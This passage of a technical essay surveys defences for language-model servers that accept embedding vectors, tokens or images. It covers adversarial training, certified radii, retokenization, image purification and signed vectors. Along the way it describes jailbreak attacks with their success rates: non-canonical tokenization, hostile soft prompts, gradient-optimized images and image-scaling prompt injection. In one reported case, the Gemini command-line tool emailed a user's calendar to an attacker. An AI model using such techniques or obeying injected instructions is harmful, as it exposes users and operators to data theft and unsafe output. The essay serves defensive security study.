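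Limiting inputs to small balls around tokens also excludes most of the inputs that token replacement destroys. In five of the six models whose soft prompts the last section described, the typical trained vector had moved far outside a 5% ball around its starting token. In the sixth, GPT-OSS, the median cosine of 0.999 means a shift of only about 4.5% if training left the vectors' lengths unchanged, so a useful soft prompt can fit inside the ball, and a hostile one might too. Easley and Farquhar considered limiting their attacks geometrically, but found that successful unrestricted attacks already had nearly the same lengths and directions as the original embeddings, so a ball would have to be very small to stop them.

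The *convex hull* of the table rows contains every weighted average of them, with weights that are at least zero and add up to one. In the drawing, it is the triangle with cat, dog and fish at its corners. The point (1, 1) is in the hull because it is half cat, a quarter dog and a quarter fish. A server can use linear programming to test whether a vector is in the hull, but the calculation has one unknown weight for each token in the vocabulary.

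A model that behaves well on every token may still misbehave on mixtures of tokens, which make up the hull. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request when the product x × y exceeds 3. The product is zero for cat, dog and fish, but 4 for (2, 2), an equal mixture of dog and fish. Real models are far more complicated functions, so testing them on tokens doesn't guarantee how they will behave on mixtures.

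Checking that each vector lies in a box, ball or hull makes a server safe only if that entire region is inside the behaviour set S. The model has to be robust at every point the check allows, and the region's shape alone can't ensure that.

### Training the model to resist nearby vectors

Developers can try to make the model robust within each ball. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trained models on harmful requests whose embeddings they had altered to provoke compliance. At each step, they searched for shifts δ₁, …, δₙ, one for each token, that made a harmful reply most likely, subject to

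‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i.

They then adjusted the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely for the altered request. They used radii of 5 to 10% of the average embedding length, on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They wanted the models to resist text attacks, but searched among vectors instead of tokens because this took less computation. The whole training took 299 times less computation than an earlier method that used token attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a successor, MixAT, which adds some token attacks to the training and has a similar running time.

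In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) applied the method with a radius of 0.05 to six models. They measured how often a standard token attack succeeded and how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Answers preferred before | Answers preferred after |
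|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 76.9 | 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 91.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 91.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 |

Every model became harder to attack but also less useful for ordinary tasks. Relative to its starting point, Mistral gained the most resistance and lost the most usefulness. Fu and Wang's own variant, which also evens out the embedding table, raised Mistral's last figure to 29.1% and Vicuna's to 65.1%, but lowered Llama 3.1's to 29.7%. Fu and Wang also proved that, for a simplified transformer without softmax, a bound on the error under attack shrinks as the training radius grows.

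These tests used text attacks, so they don't measure how the trained models respond to hostile vectors inside the ball. Other researchers have tested defences against vectors directly. Easley and Farquhar trained models to represent harmful instructions internally as if they were instructions the models refuse. In the same round of training, they trained other layers to evade the change in new ways. The success rate of free vectors fell from 95.3% to 49.2% on Gemma 2 9B and from 93.8% to 28.1% on Llama 3.1 8B, with almost no loss of general ability. But the attack ignored any part of the gradient smaller than 0.000002, and without that restriction it nearly always succeeded against every defence they tried. Simko and colleagues reduced the rate to 30.6% on Llama 3 8B and 25.9% on Qwen3 8B with their best defences.

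Easley and Farquhar's training did far better against the token attack, reducing its success rate on Gemma from 57.1% to 1.5%. Token replacement and training therefore seem to work well together, because replacement limits the attacker to token inputs, where the training is much more effective. But the 1.5% comes from one kind of token attack, and many defences with similar scores have failed against attackers who adapted to them.

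### What a certificate would have to cover

Adversarial training is tested by attacking the model, so a better attack can always change the result.

 A *certificate* is instead a proof that the model's verdict stays the same for every input within some radius, whatever attack anyone invents. For inputs made of continuous numbers, *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the bound

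R ≥ M / (√2 × L),

where R is the radius, M is the gap between the model's highest score and the next highest, and L is the most that the scores can change per unit of distance.

Proving that L is small is difficult for a large model. A simple method multiplies together the limits for each layer. If each of 32 layers could at most double a change, L would be 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and a gap of 1 would certify a radius of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Rounding a vector to 16 bits normally moves it much further than that.

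Smoothing avoids this calculation. The defender gives a classifier many randomly altered copies of an input and works out how far an attacker could shift the overall vote. For language models, the certified radius is usually the number of tokens that anyone can change without affecting the verdict, as in *CluCERT* (2025). In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), a detector of harmful prompts built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens, whereas Easley and Farquhar's attack added 60.

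*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains why larger radii are hard to get when each copy keeps only some of the tokens. Suppose each copy keeps 10 tokens out of 100. If an attacker changes two tokens, about 81% of the copies contain neither of them. If the attacker changes 20, fewer than 10% of the copies contain none of them. Keeping fewer tokens would leave more copies free of changed tokens, but the classifier would have less text to judge.

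None of these token certificates covers a ball of vectors, because an attacker can alter every position slightly without changing any token. For text, replacing each vector with that of its nearest token covers this case. All vectors nearest the same token then give the model the same input, so its behaviour is constant across them and the proof needs no bound on L. If Dubey and colleagues' random changes leave each vector closest to its original token, replacement undoes the attack by restoring the original prompt.

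## Can inputs be rewritten into a standard form before the model reads them?

Replacing each vector with its nearest token is an example of *canonicalization*, which means rewriting all equivalent inputs into one standard form before a program uses them. It can stop an attack that depends on an unusual form, but not one that can also be expressed in the standard form.

### Two requirements

Let c be the rewriting procedure, and write x ~ y when two inputs have the same meaning. Canonicalization requires that

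1. c(c(x)) = c(x), so that applying it twice changes nothing more;
2. c(x) = c(y) whenever x ~ y, so that inputs with the same meaning get the same form.

A procedure that turned every input into an empty message would satisfy both, so a useful one must also preserve meaning: c(x) ~ x.

The first requirement matters when several components rewrite the same input. For example, a filter that deletes every "cat" in a single pass turns "ccatat" into "cat".

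Text in Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, can be rewritten into a standard form. For example, "é" can be stored as one character or as a plain "e" followed by an accent that attaches to it. The two look identical on screen, but a program that compares them number by number finds them different. Unicode normalization uses the same one of the two spellings everywhere. A stricter version also replaces variants such as the full-width letters of East Asian typography with ordinary letters, but it turns 5² into 52, which changes the meaning. As with token replacement, a filter has to run after this step, or it will miss a forbidden word written in full-width letters.

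Network traffic can be ambiguous too. Suppose a sender transmits "cat" as bytes 1 to 3 of a message and "rs" as bytes 3 and 4. A computer that keeps the earlier copy of byte 3 reads "cats", and one that keeps the later copy reads "cars". If a security monitor and the server behind it follow different rules, the monitor inspects a different message from the one the server reads. A traffic normalizer placed in front of both resolves the overlap once and forwards only the result. This doesn't change messages from honest senders, because their repeated bytes match.

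In both examples, the definition of which inputs count as the same comes from outside the program. Unicode publishes tables of equivalent characters, and a network connection is supposed to carry a single sequence of bytes.

### One string, many token sequences

A tokenizer always cuts a given text the same way, but other cuts are possible. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokenizer cuts into "p" and "enguin", although its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin". A seven-letter word can be cut in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and each one is a valid token sequence if all its pieces are in the vocabulary. The sequence the tokenizer produces is called the canonical tokenization.

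Models can still perform well when text is split into tokens in a non-standard way. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their performance when the text was split at random, and up to 90.8% when every character was a separate token. These results are for English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that the effect varies considerably with the language, the model and the task.

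Changing how a text is split into tokens disrupts a model's refusals more than its ability to interpret the text. Geh and colleagues searched for token splits of a harmful request that made a compliant reply more likely, without changing the text itself. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how fully it answered the request. The table gives the average scores on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

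| Model | Canonical tokens | Added gibberish | Non-canonical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.275 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 | 0.170 | 0.150 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.214 |

The scores are still low on average, and the models have only one to seven billion parameters. But the method also strengthened other attacks. On OLMo 2, an attack that wraps the request in fluent text scored 0.239 alone and 0.670 with non-canonical tokens. The share of requests that Llama Guard failed to flag rose from 3.3% to 16.2%, although the search had not targeted Llama Guard. Geh and colleagues suggest that models learn what non-canonical tokenizations mean during pre-training, while safety training, which uses much less text, covers mainly canonical ones.

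A server can remove the sender's choice by *retokenizing*. If D decodes tokens into text and E is the tokenizer, it replaces the token sequence t with

c(t) = E(D(t)).

Decoding an input to text and encoding that text again, c(x) = E(D(x)), fully canonicalizes the input. Two sequences with the same text get the same form because c depends only on the text. Applying c again changes nothing as long as decoding undoes encoding, so that D(E(s)) = s for every text s. Sassaman and colleagues identified failures of this condition as openings for attackers in network protocols generally.

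Geh and colleagues note that retokenizing completely solves the problem if tokens and texts correspond one to one, which they don't in most deployed models. In Gemma 2, for example, tokens 330 and 235317 both decode to "q". Gemma 2 has 8,381 such pairs, OLMo 2 has 121,995 and Llama 3 has 309,862. Many of Llama 3's pairs probably consist of character fragments that all decode to the same placeholder, since 787 such fragments would make 309,291 pairs. A server can avoid the placeholder by joining the bytes of all the tokens before decoding them. The remaining conflicts should matter little for security, because the conversion is meant to remove the sender's choice between tokens with the same text, such as the two for "q".

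Dynamo could use this method, because its clients can send token IDs. The server should retokenize only the client's own content and add role markers afterwards. Otherwise, the text of a forged marker might turn back into a real one. Some honest users would lose the benefits of choosing their own tokenization. Zheng and colleagues found that cutting text into single characters improved results on string manipulation and code by up to 14%, and that grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic with large numbers by 33%. Retokenizing also doesn't stop jailbreaks written in ordinary text.

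### Why vectors have no standard form

A program can check whether two token sequences represent the same text. For embedding vectors, it can check only whether two inputs store the same values in different ways. For example, bfloat16 has separate bit patterns for positive and negative zero, and vLLM accepts two array shapes for the same prompt. A server can safely convert these variants to a standard form, but the differences between them have almost no effect on what the model does.

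Two vectors could count as equivalent if the model behaves the same way with either one. This would be a better definition than having the same nearest token, but checking it means comparing the model's replies to both vectors in every possible prompt. The nearest token is easy to check, but using it treats a trained soft prompt as an inexact version of ordinary words. Defining equivalence by closeness also fails. If a rewriting gives the same result for any two vectors less than some small distance apart, it gives the same result for all vectors, because one can get from any vector to any other in steps shorter than that distance, and the result stays the same at each step.

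The same argument applies to images. Nobody can see a change of one brightness level in one pixel, yet enough of these changes can turn any picture into any other. A rewriting that ignored every invisible change would therefore turn all pictures into the same picture. Any useful rewriting must have boundaries where a tiny change to the input switches the output, and an attacker can look for them. A server can prevent this only by rejecting inputs near the boundaries. That works for embedded text, because legitimate vectors lie almost exactly on rows of the embedding table, with empty space between them. Legitimate images and soft prompts have no such gaps, so the server would reject some of them too.

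Rounding doesn't limit an attacker much either. If a server kept only the sign of each number, a vector of 4,096 numbers would still carry 4,096 bits, about 240 times as many as a token. Rounding this coarsely would also ruin most vectors from honest users.

Every rewriting method for images and vectors therefore embodies a choice about what counts as noise.

| Method | What it treats as noise | Does a second pass change the result? |
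|---|---|---|
| Fewer colour levels | Small differences in brightness | No |
| JPEG compression | Fine detail | Usually very little |
| Resizing to a fixed size | Anything smaller than a new pixel | No |
| Diffusion purification | Whatever looks unlike the training images | Yes, because it is random |
| Discrete image codes | Differences too small to change the code | Possibly, if the server decodes and re-encodes the image |
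| Description in text | Everything the description leaves out | No, if the server leaves text alone |

All of them except the last need the original image. A server that receives only precomputed embeddings has no picture to compress or purify.

### Compressing and shrinking images

The simplest methods try to remove an attack by discarding detail. For example, reducing each colour value from 8 bits to 3 leaves 8 levels instead of 256, each covering 32 of the old values. A change from 100 to 108 then disappears because both values fall in the range from 96 to 127. But a change from 124 to 132 crosses into the next range, so the rewriting turns a difference of 8 into one of 32. An attacker allowed to change each value by up to 8 can push half of all values across a boundary.

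JPEG compression does something similar with patterns instead of single values. It splits the picture into small blocks, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, more heavily for the fine ones.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested such methods on the inputs to a shopping agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images. The agent saw a web page with five products and had to pick the one a user had asked for. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product to make the agent choose it. The alterations changed brightness by up to 64 of 255 levels, which was visible, but people could still recognize the products.

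JPEG compression at medium quality reduced the agent's accuracy on unaltered pages by 3 percentage points. Against an attacker who didn't know about the JPEG step but had made the changes robust to ordinary web processing, the agent chose correctly on 40.0% of pages. Its accuracy fell to 8.3% when the attacker optimized through the JPEG step. Adding random noise did little better, with accuracy falling from 39.6% to 12.1%.

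An attacker doesn't need to know the exact compression setting. In another test, on photographs containing text, Lin and colleagues first used attacks designed to survive JPEG qualities from 60 to 95. Compressing the images at quality 20 left the agent with 66.9% accuracy. When they added an attack designed for qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 57.1%.

Stronger settings reduce accuracy for honest users. Existing purification software often shrinks images to 256 by 256 pixels, which keeps about one pixel in eight of the shopping page. One purifier that did this lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points, even with no attack. The same purifier lowered accuracy by 4.0 points when it ran at full resolution.

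Choosing what to discard is hard because the attack and the useful content can occupy the same pixels. Attacks that altered only the strokes of the letters in a photograph succeeded on 64% of images, while attacks on an equal area without text succeeded on 5%. Smoothing away changes to the strokes also blurs the letters that the agent has to read.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before a classifier sees them. Their method, DiffPure, first adds random noise ε to the image x,

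x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε,

where α is between 0 and 1 and a smaller α means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise and produces a clean-looking picture. The idea is that the added noise drowns the attacker's changes and the diffusion model restores only what is typical of real images.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images never become easier to tell apart as noise increases. But too much noise also hides an image's subject, so the method depends on choosing the right amount.

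The added noise hides changes to single pixels much better than changes spread evenly over a patch. Suppose colour values run from −1 to 1, α is 0.95, and the attacker changes each value by 8 of 255 levels, or 0.063. The formula shrinks this change to 0.061 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.22, so in any single pixel the noise is nearly four times as large as the attack. But if the attacker shifts a patch of 100 pixels in the same direction, the noise averages out over the patch to about 0.022, and the attack is nearly three times as large as the noise. The diffusion model cannot distinguish such a smooth shift from part of the picture.

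Nie and colleagues reported that a classifier behind DiffPure correctly classified about 71% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Later evaluations lowered this figure by improving the attack's gradients. Nie and colleagues had approximated the gradients because calculating them through the many denoising steps takes a lot of memory. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) compared this approximation with gradients taken through a shortened version of the denoising process. With the same kind of attack, the classifier's accuracy was 74.38% under the old gradients and 46.84% under the new ones. Accuracy with a related purifier fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

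Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, calculated the exact gradients by saving only the image at each step and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. They measured 42.75% when averaging the classifier's output over 50 purified copies of each image.

Attackers can also exploit smooth changes. *TARO* (2026) tested a version of DiffPure against a low-frequency attack, which spreads its changes over large areas to resemble natural variation, and the classifier got 0.0% of the images right. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the attack limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes. TARO's own purifier did much better in the same test, but it is too new for many people to have tried to break it.

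DiffPure gives different results on two passes over the same image, so it is not canonicalization. According to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), this randomness is the main source of protection. When the attacker knew which random numbers the defence would use, the defence could no longer remove the attack. A real attacker wouldn't know these numbers, but could average over many draws or try again. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers tend to smooth or redirect the attack and rarely restore the original image. It also found that diffusion purifiers noticeably change clean images.

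Lin and colleagues' shopping agent provides the most recent comparison. They ran several diffusion purifiers at full resolution and then attacked through them.

| Purifier | Points lost on clean pages | Correct, attacker unaware (%) | Correct, attacker aware (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, a method that adds more noise where the model's image encoder responds most | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
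| The same with more noise elsewhere | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

These results are far better than JPEG's 8.3%, and the last row is the best reason to take purification seriously. But Lin and colleagues call the figures for the informed attacker upper bounds, and such figures can fall a long way when somebody finds better gradients, as DiffPure's did. The test also covered only 60 pages.

Some purifiers try to estimate from the image how much noise to add. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) introduced DiffCAP, which adds noise until the image's embedding meets a stopping rule. It needs much less noise than DiffPure. On 20 of the shopping pages, however, the agent using DiffCAP was right only 25% of the time against the unaware attacker and 10% against the informed one. Another purifier, SSNI, barely raised its estimate when the photo had been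 attacked, because a smooth change looked like ordinary content. The agent was right on 56.7% of pages with SSNI and on 75.0% with a fixed noise level that did the same harm to honest users.

### Discrete image codes

Some models convert images into symbols using an image tokenizer, which encodes the picture as vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list of codes. Chameleon, an open model from Meta, represents an image as 1,024 codes. At no more than 14 bits per code, an image carries at most 14,336 bits, about as much as 840 tokens of text, compared with 2.7 million bits in an image for LLaVA-1.5. The model can receive only codes from this list, so every user's images lose fine detail, but an attacker also has far fewer inputs to choose from.

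The replacement step also blocks gradients, as rounding does. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, trained two smooth stand-ins for this step. One turned each of the encoder's vectors directly into an embedding for the language model, and the other turned it into a weighted mixture of codes. They optimized a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests and tested it first with the stand-in and then with the real tokenizer. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

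| Stand-in used to find the image | Stand-in still in place | Real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct embedding | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixture of codes | 71.3 | 47.5 |

Only the last column shows an attack on a normal server. The codes stopped the first type of image completely, because the attack relied on embeddings that no code could produce. Images of the second type still worked about half the time, compared with 2.5% for the requests alone, because their content survived as a sequence of valid codes.

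The 47.5% result depended heavily on the temperature, which controls how widely the mixture spreads over different codes. With the real tokenizer, Rando and colleagues got 0.0% at a temperature of 1, 36.0% at 4, 47.5% at 6, 7.8% at 8 and 0.0% at 10. Chameleon dates from 2024, and a better attack might well succeed more often.

Image codes make it possible to apply perplexity filtering, a text defence, to images. Chameleon predicts image codes as it predicts words, so a server can calculate an image's perplexity. But the hostile images had lower perplexity than harmless ones, so a filter that rejects improbable inputs would have let them through.

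The codes also fail the second requirement of canonicalization, because images that look the same can get very different codes. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) changed images by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to see. The average accuracy of a classifier built on UniTok, a recent image tokenizer, fell from 84.1% to 0.0%. Retraining the tokenizer to give attacked images the same codes as the originals raised accuracy on attacked images to 65.1%, but lowered it on unaltered images to 77.8%. When the attack could change images by up to 4 levels, accuracy after retraining was 50.1%.

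The number of codes that change is a poor measure of harm. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, attacked LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images, through its tokenizer. Random changes too small to see altered 75% of the codes and did no damage. Two deliberate attacks each altered nearly all of the codes. One stopped moving a vector once its code had changed, and 98% of the model's answers stayed the same. The other continued, moving the vectors about twice as far, and left only 1% of the answers correct. The model reported advanced eye disease in a healthy retina and called a malignant skin lesion benign.

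A server therefore can't detect an attack by counting unexpected codes. Neighbouring codes evidently mean similar things to the model, so the codes still form something like a continuous space with a coarse grid over it. Loughzali and colleagues also tried six defences, including added noise and retraining, but none fixed every failure.

### Rewriting through text

The most drastic rewriting replaces an image with a written description and gives the language model only that description. Every input vector is then a row of the embedding table, people can read exactly what the model receives, and text filters work normally. This may also improve safety because developers have concentrated safety training on text. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* that harmful requests written in a code of visual symbols succeeded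 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent code in text.

A description of 100 tokens holds at most 1,700 bits, so it leaves out nearly everything in the picture. That may be acceptable for a service that sorts holiday photographs, but not for one that reads X-rays or answers questions about small print. Someone asking a question usually cares about a particular detail, which the description may omit.

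Two kinds of attack remain. If the image contains written instructions, an accurate description will repeat them, and the model receives an ordinary prompt injection in text. The attacker can also target the component that writes the description, which still has to process the original image. Bhagwatkar and colleagues altered an image until its codes matched those of a different picture, which made a multimodal model produce a caption of the attacker's choice. A safety filter would then receive a description that is fluent and harmless but false. The researchers needed only the image tokenizer, not the language model.

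A server could treat vectors in the same way by decoding them to text and encoding the text again. For embedded text, this is a table lookup. It could also work for a compressed context if the vector makes the model recite the original document. The server would run a filter on the recited text, then supply that text in place of the vector. Like token replacement, this would remove any hidden effect of the vector, but it would also undo the compression. In Tarasov and colleagues' experiments, each vector held about 1,438 tokens on average, so the server would have to generate that many tokens and then put them all in the prompt to replace one vector.

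A soft prompt trained for customer service has no original document to recover. Someone could write an instruction with roughly the same effect, but if that worked well enough, the client could have sent the instruction instead.

### When rewriting reveals the attack

A rewriting step can also create an attack that wasn't visible in the original. Many AI services shrink large images before the model processes them. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that look harmless at the full size the user sees but show written instructions at the reduced size the model receives.

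The effect occurs because shrinking an image can discard most of its pixels. A program that reduces an image to a quarter of its width and height by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction keeps one pixel in 16. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls everything the model receives, but leaves most of what a person sees unchanged. More refined methods calculate each new pixel from several old ones, but they give some of these much more weight than others, so an attacker can target those instead.

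Trail of Bits, a security company, used such images against Google's Gemini command-line tool, web interface and API, as well as Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark. In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool an apparently ordinary picture. The picture contained hidden text with instructions to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool did so without asking, because it was configured to approve all such actions automatically. Vertex AI Studio made the problem worse by displaying the full-size picture instead of the one the model received.

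This is a parser differential like the PayPal certificate, with the user as one of the two readers. It can also arise between programs, because common image libraries implement the same shrinking method in slightly different ways. A safety filter that uses one library and a model server that uses another may therefore process different pictures from the same file. Trail of Bits had to identify each service's method before attacking it, and did so by submitting test patterns and studying the results, so keeping the method secret would offer little protection. The team's Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extends the warning to audio conversion, dithering (imitating missing colours with patterns of dots) and other preparatory steps.

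Trail of Bits recommends that services limit the size of uploads and not shrink images at all, rather than look for a safer way to shrink them. In LangSec's terms, this replaces rewriting with recognition, because the server rejects an oversized image instead of repairing it. A service that must shrink images should do it once, at the start, and pass the same result to the filter, the model and the user's screen. The user should also have to confirm any sensitive action that text in an image could trigger, because a preview doesn't help if nobody looks at it.

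## Can a server control where vectors come from instead of inspecting them?

Sassaman and colleagues argue that a system can't be secure in practice if its valid inputs can't be parsed simply. When no good recognizer exists, a designer can still change what the system accepts, by having the server refuse vectors altogether or take them only from a source it has reason to trust. The table shows how four such arrangements would treat the test inputs used earlier to compare definitions of a well-formed embedding.

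| Input | Server runs the encoder | Encoder signs its vectors | Trusted users only | Restricted message language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Client can't send them | Reject | Accept from a trusted user | Client can't send them |
| Honest soft prompt | Client can't send it | Reject, unless the operator signs it | Accept from a trusted user | Client can't send it |
| Hostile soft prompt | Client can't send it | Reject, unless the operator signs it by mistake | Accept from a trusted user | Client can't send it |
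| Adversarial image | Accept | Accept | Accept from a trusted user | Client can't send it |

### Running the encoder on the server

In the simplest arrangement, clients send only ordinary media:

1. The client sends text, an image file or a recording.
2. The server parses the file according to its format and rejects it if it is malformed.
3. The server runs whatever filters it has on the content.
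4. The server's own tokenizer or encoder produces the vectors and passes them straight to the model.

If the server computes the embeddings itself, every vector is either a row of the embedding table or an output of the encoder. Deciding whether an encoder could have produced a given vector is infeasible in general, but the server doesn't have to, because it computed the vector. This also reduces network traffic. An uncompressed image for LLaVA-1.5 takes about 339,000 bytes, while its 576 embeddings take 4.7 million at 16 bits per number. However, encoding adds to the server's computation.

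Adversarial images and plain-text jailbreaks still get through. Clients with their own soft prompts or specialized embedding models can no longer use them, although the operator can still offer a list of tested soft prompts.

The proxy that NVIDIA describes for NIM comes close to controlling where vectors come from, because it embeds text before the inference server receives it. NVIDIA's diagram shows clients sending the proxy either text or ready-made embeddings. Outside clients can't supply their own vectors if the operator runs the proxy, makes it refuse embeddings, and has the inference server accept connections only from the proxy.

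### Accepting only signed vectors

When the encoder and the language model run on different machines, an intruder on the network between them could alter the vectors. A digital signature lets the server detect this. The encoder writes its vectors in a fixed format, computes a hash of the bytes and signs the hash with a secret key. The server recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one bit has changed.

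J. Peter Brady and Sean Smith applied a similar idea to functions within one program in a tool they presented at LangSec's 2026 workshop. The tool works out where a program needs parsers. A value that passes through a function unchanged keeps its validation status, so only changed values need a new check. A signature does the same for vectors sent between machines. It shows that the vectors haven't changed since the encoder produced them, so any check on the original image still counts.

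The encoder should sign the request's identifier, the model's version and the role of the content along with the embedding. Otherwise, someone who intercepted the signed embedding of a document could reuse it in another request, for example inside a system message.

The format also matters, because the same content written in two ways gives two different hashes. CBCL, O'Connor's language for messages between agents, solves this by writing every message in a standard form before signing it. The headerless format described earlier would work for embeddings, since it has only one way to write a given array. O'Connor leaves distributing keys and revoking stolen ones to whoever deploys the system, and an operator who signs embeddings would have to arrange both.

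A signature identifies a key, but not the software that used it. If the encoder runs on the client's computer, the client may be able to extract the key and sign any vectors. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. The encoder runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program even from the machine's owner. The chip signs a hash of the program, so a server can confirm that an unmodified encoder produced the vectors.

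*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same hardware as a way to hide prompts from a server. It notes that the guarantees depend on specific hardware and a large amount of trusted software, and that known flaws, or patterns in timing and resource use, can still reveal secrets. An attested encoder on a client's device would be especially exposed, because the attacker would own the machine and could study it for as long as they liked. An attacker who extracted the signing key could then sign any vector.

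Even flawless attestation proves only where a vector came from. An uncompromised encoder that receives an adversarial image will sign the resulting vector. The operator could have the encoder run a filter first and sign only what passes, but adversarial images that get past the filter would still produce signed vectors.

### Admitting only trusted users

vLLM advises admitting only trusted users, citing the risk of crashes from wrongly shaped embeddings. A complete shape check would remove that risk, but the advice would still apply because a vector of the right shape can make the model comply with harmful requests.

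vLLM's clients can put embeddings in the system message, so a sensible test of whom to trust with the feature is whether the operator would let that person write the system prompt or replace the model. Customers of a public chatbot would fail, but a company's own researchers working with an open model would usually pass, because vectors give them nothing they couldn't get by changing the weights.

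A single flag turns on embedding inputs for a whole vLLM server, so an operator who wants to admit only some users needs a separate server or an access check in front of the shared one. Even trusted clients can send untrustworthy vectors. A developer may download a soft prompt from a stranger, and an application may forward embeddings from its own users.

Restricting access does make attackers easier to trace. The operator knows which account sent each vector and can close that account after an incident. This may deter an employee, but it will do little to deter an intruder who has stolen the employee's password.

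### Replacing vectors with a small language

Agents that now pass each other hidden states could send messages in a formal language instead. CBCL shows what this would involve. A simple message looks like this:

`(tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm")`

Messages can contain other messages, so a regular language would be too weak. Some context-free grammars give one message two possible structures, so two parsers might interpret it differently. O'Connor chose the deterministic context-free class because every language in it has an unambiguous grammar.

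CBCL has eight built-in message types, and agents can add more by sending each other definitions, which O'Connor calls dialects. A logistics dialect, for example, might define "track-shipment" as shorthand for a longer message to a tracking service. Definitions are themselves CBCL messages, so agents don't need a second parser for them. Before installing a dialect, an agent checks three rules:

- *No recursion.* A new message type can't refer to itself, directly or through other types. One of O'Connor's test attacks defines "bomb x" as "bomb (bomb x)". Each round of expansion would double the number of bombs, giving more than a billion after 30 rounds.
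- *Limited resources.* A dialect must declare its limits in advance, and they can't exceed 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters after expansion and one second for verification.
- *A fixed core.* A dialect can't redefine the built-in types. This stops an attacker from redefining "tell" as a command that deletes a database table.

Adding vocabulary could still make the language harder to parse, because the union of two deterministic context-free languages is not always deterministic. CBCL avoids this by requiring each dialect message to begin with the dialect's name, so the parser can select the right grammar. O'Connor proved in Lean that installing a dialect this way keeps the language deterministic context-free. The proofs contain 176 theorems and also cover the three rules.

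The version intended for practical use is a separate program written in Rust. The proofs don't cover it directly, so O'Connor tests it against a parser extracted from them. The Rust program processes a simple message in under 400 nanoseconds.

These guarantees limit what agents can express. A dialect can't add up the items on an invoice, compute a checksum over other fields or confirm that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation. Ordinary application code has to do that work, and the proofs don't cover it.

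Agents that used to share hidden states would lose far more. O'Connor cites research showing that a model loses information when it turns its internal state into ordinary language, and argues that a formal language avoids the problem by making the agents' coordination explicit. The argument is plausible for shipments and payments, where a few named fields hold everything that matters, but less convincing for tasks where nobody has defined the useful content, which is why the agents share hidden states.

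Valid messages can also carry hostile text. The note about the meeting is a free-form string, and an attacker could replace it with an order to ignore previous instructions without breaking the grammar. O'Connor is right that an agent's parser "never conflates instructions with data", but a language model that reads the string afterwards may still obey it. O'Connor accepts that CBCL guarantees syntax and not meaning, and leaves the agents' tools and actions out of its scope.

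### Marking data inside the model

An input can come from an approved source and still contain instructions that the model shouldn't follow, such as a command hidden in an email. Operators often mark such data with delimiters or warnings in the prompt, which *Semantic Overlays* (2026) calls "forgeable text". Operators can instead label each token by its source and build the label into the model's computation. The application can assign the labels reliably because it knows which text came from the user and which from an email.

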